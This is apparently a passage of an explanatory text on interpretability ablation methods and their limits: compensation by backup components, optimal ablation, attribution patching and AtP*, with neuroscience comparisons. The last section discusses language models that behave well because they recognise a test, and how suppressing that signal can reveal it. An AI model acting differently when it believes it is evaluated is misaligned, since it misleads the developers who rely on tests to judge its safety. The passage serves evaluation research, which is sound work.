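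Graded interventions show how compensation develops as the loss grows. In the example, an experimenter could reduce A's output in steps and see whether B takes over gradually or only once A falls below a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues found a nearly proportional response in most of the units they tested. In three of their four models, two neurons carry most of the signal, and weakening both slightly made the other parts respond more strongly than the sum of their responses to weakening each one alone. The researchers explain that when only one neuron is weakened, the other still carries part of the signal. Graded knockouts of single parts can therefore understate compensation, as complete ones do.

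Graded changes can still be unrealistic. If a part normally outputs either 0 or 10, a half-strength knockout can make it output 5, a value that later parts may never otherwise receive.

### Recording and freezing the parts downstream

Recording the activity of downstream parts during a knockout shows whether they change, which can't be seen from the final score. But a change in activity doesn't establish a function. Jonas and Kording found five transistors in a microprocessor whose switching rate closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, though none directly controls it.

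Fakhar and Hilgetag found that the single lesions that most disrupted the correlations between neurons also tended to lower the score most, which seemed to confirm the single-lesion ranking. But Shapley values had no such relation to the disruption. Two measures of the same lesion can agree because both miss the same effects.

Freezing goes further than recording because it tests whether the change matters, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads.

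A frozen part keeps its output from the intact run while other parts respond to the damage, so later layers may receive a combination of outputs that would never normally occur. Freezing prevents harmful changes as well as helpful ones, and unfrozen parts may compensate for the frozen part.

### Less disruptive replacement values

Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the least harmful constant. It is a good remedy for the error about T, because the best constant would be T's normal output, or another value that works as well, and the loss would be zero. It can also improve on mean ablation. For the part that outputs either 0 or 10, the mean of 5 may disrupt later parts, while optimal ablation could use 0, 10 or whatever constant works best.

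However, optimal ablation does not correct the error about A, because B can still compensate. The search might even select the value for A that makes B respond most strongly. The measured loss would then be 3 or less, although A supplies all 10 points in the intact system. Optimal ablation reduces errors from misleading values, but the experimenter still needs joint knockouts or freezing to deal with compensation.

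### Estimating effects that cancel

Some methods, such as attribution patching, estimate the effect of a knockout without performing it. Attribution patching uses a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a component's activation changes slightly. It multiplies this rate by the difference between the normal activation and its replacement to estimate the total effect. One backward pass through the model provides the gradients for all components, so the method takes much less computation than ablating each component in turn.

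A gradient-based estimate of an important component's effect can be close to zero if the component's effects cancel. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and a later layer responds to the head by subtracting 0.5. The gradient combines both routes, so the head appears to do nothing. AtP*, a method that Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, includes a correction called GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute size of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that subtracts 0.5, the head's direct effect becomes visible. AtP* also corrects an error that arises when an attention head focuses so strongly on one token that small changes hardly affect it.

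GradDrop helps with cancellation, but it can't reliably find a dormant backup. If B has no influence while A is working, blocking one route does not give B any. This helps explain why AtP* did so much worse than CoAx at finding the backup heads from the intact model alone. The difference is clearest in average precision, which mainly reflects the top of the ranking. Gong and colleagues report 0.098 for AtP* and 0.557 for CoAx, compared with about 0.06 for a random ranking. On their main measure, AtP* nearly matched CoAx once they also applied it after removing the name movers.

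### What neuroscientists can do instead

Most of these remedies have some counterpart in brain research, but two require control or calculations possible only in an artificial network.

| Remedy in a network | Nearest counterpart in a brain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Joint knockout | Lesions or silencing at two sites, as in the eye-movement studies | Few combinations are practical |
| Graded intervention | Different drug doses, temperatures or laser powers | A lower dose may silence less tissue instead of weakening the signal evenly |
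| Recording downstream parts | Electrodes or brain scans | Electrodes sample few neurons, and scans measure activity indirectly |
| Freezing downstream parts | None; cutting a connection comes closest | The cut also removes normal signals |
| Less disruptive replacement | Stimulation that keeps activity within its natural patterns | It requires very precise control of single neurons |
| AtP* | None | Nobody can calculate the gradients of a brain |

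*Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* (Shenoy and Kao, 2021) describes a neuroscience counterpart to using less disruptive replacement values when ablating part of a neural network. The neurons in a circuit do not vary independently, so their joint activity usually stays within a limited set of patterns, called a manifold. A within-manifold intervention moves the circuit from one natural pattern to another, while an outside-manifold intervention produces activity that the circuit would not normally show. Electrical and light stimulation generally push activity outside the manifold unless researchers design the stimulation around the circuit's own patterns.

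To stay within the manifold, an experimenter would usually have to excite some neurons and inhibit others with millisecond precision. Cooling may sometimes come close with much less control, since it appears to slow the circuit's normal sequence of activity without pushing it outside the manifold. But cooling of this kind tests the effect of slowing a signal, not of removing it as a lesion does.

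### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Such inferences matter in AI safety when developers test a language model for harmful behaviour. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, the result may not hold in ordinary use. To check, developers can look for an internal sign of recognition, such as a direction in the residual stream that is more active in obvious tests than in ordinary requests. They can then suppress it during the test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

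If the behaviour doesn't change, the developers can conclude that the model doesn't need the suppressed signal to behave well on this test. The model may still have recognised the test, and recognition may still influence its behaviour. A second signal may carry the same information, as B does in the example. The suppressed direction may also track only something that often accompanies tests, such as a formal style of writing.

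A null result is stronger evidence if developers check whether the model still recognises the test. They can search later layers for the same information and ask the model whether it is being tested. If they still find signs of recognition, they can suppress these too and repeat the test. If behaviour stays the same once no signs remain, it is less likely to depend on recognition, although the model may represent the test in a form they did not look for.

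If harmful behaviour becomes more common, the developers can conclude that good behaviour on the test depended on something the intervention changed. This may be recognition of the test, but the direction could also, like T, carry a signal the model needs to judge any suspicious request. Or the intervention may simply have damaged the model.

Controls can help separate these explanations. Suppose the model behaves harmfully in 2% of test runs normally, in 12% with the direction suppressed, and in 3% when the developers suppress random directions by the same amount. General damage would then be unlikely to explain the increase. The developers could also suppress the direction while the model responds to realistic requests that it does not seem to take for tests. If harmful behaviour rises just as much, the direction probably supports caution in general. If harmful behaviour hardly changes,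 recognition of the test is the more likely explanation.

Even then, 12% is not an estimate of how often the model would cause harm in ordinary use. The true rate could be higher if later layers compensated for part of the suppression, or lower if the intervention caused some of the harmful behaviour. But the developers do learn that they should not rely on the original 2%.
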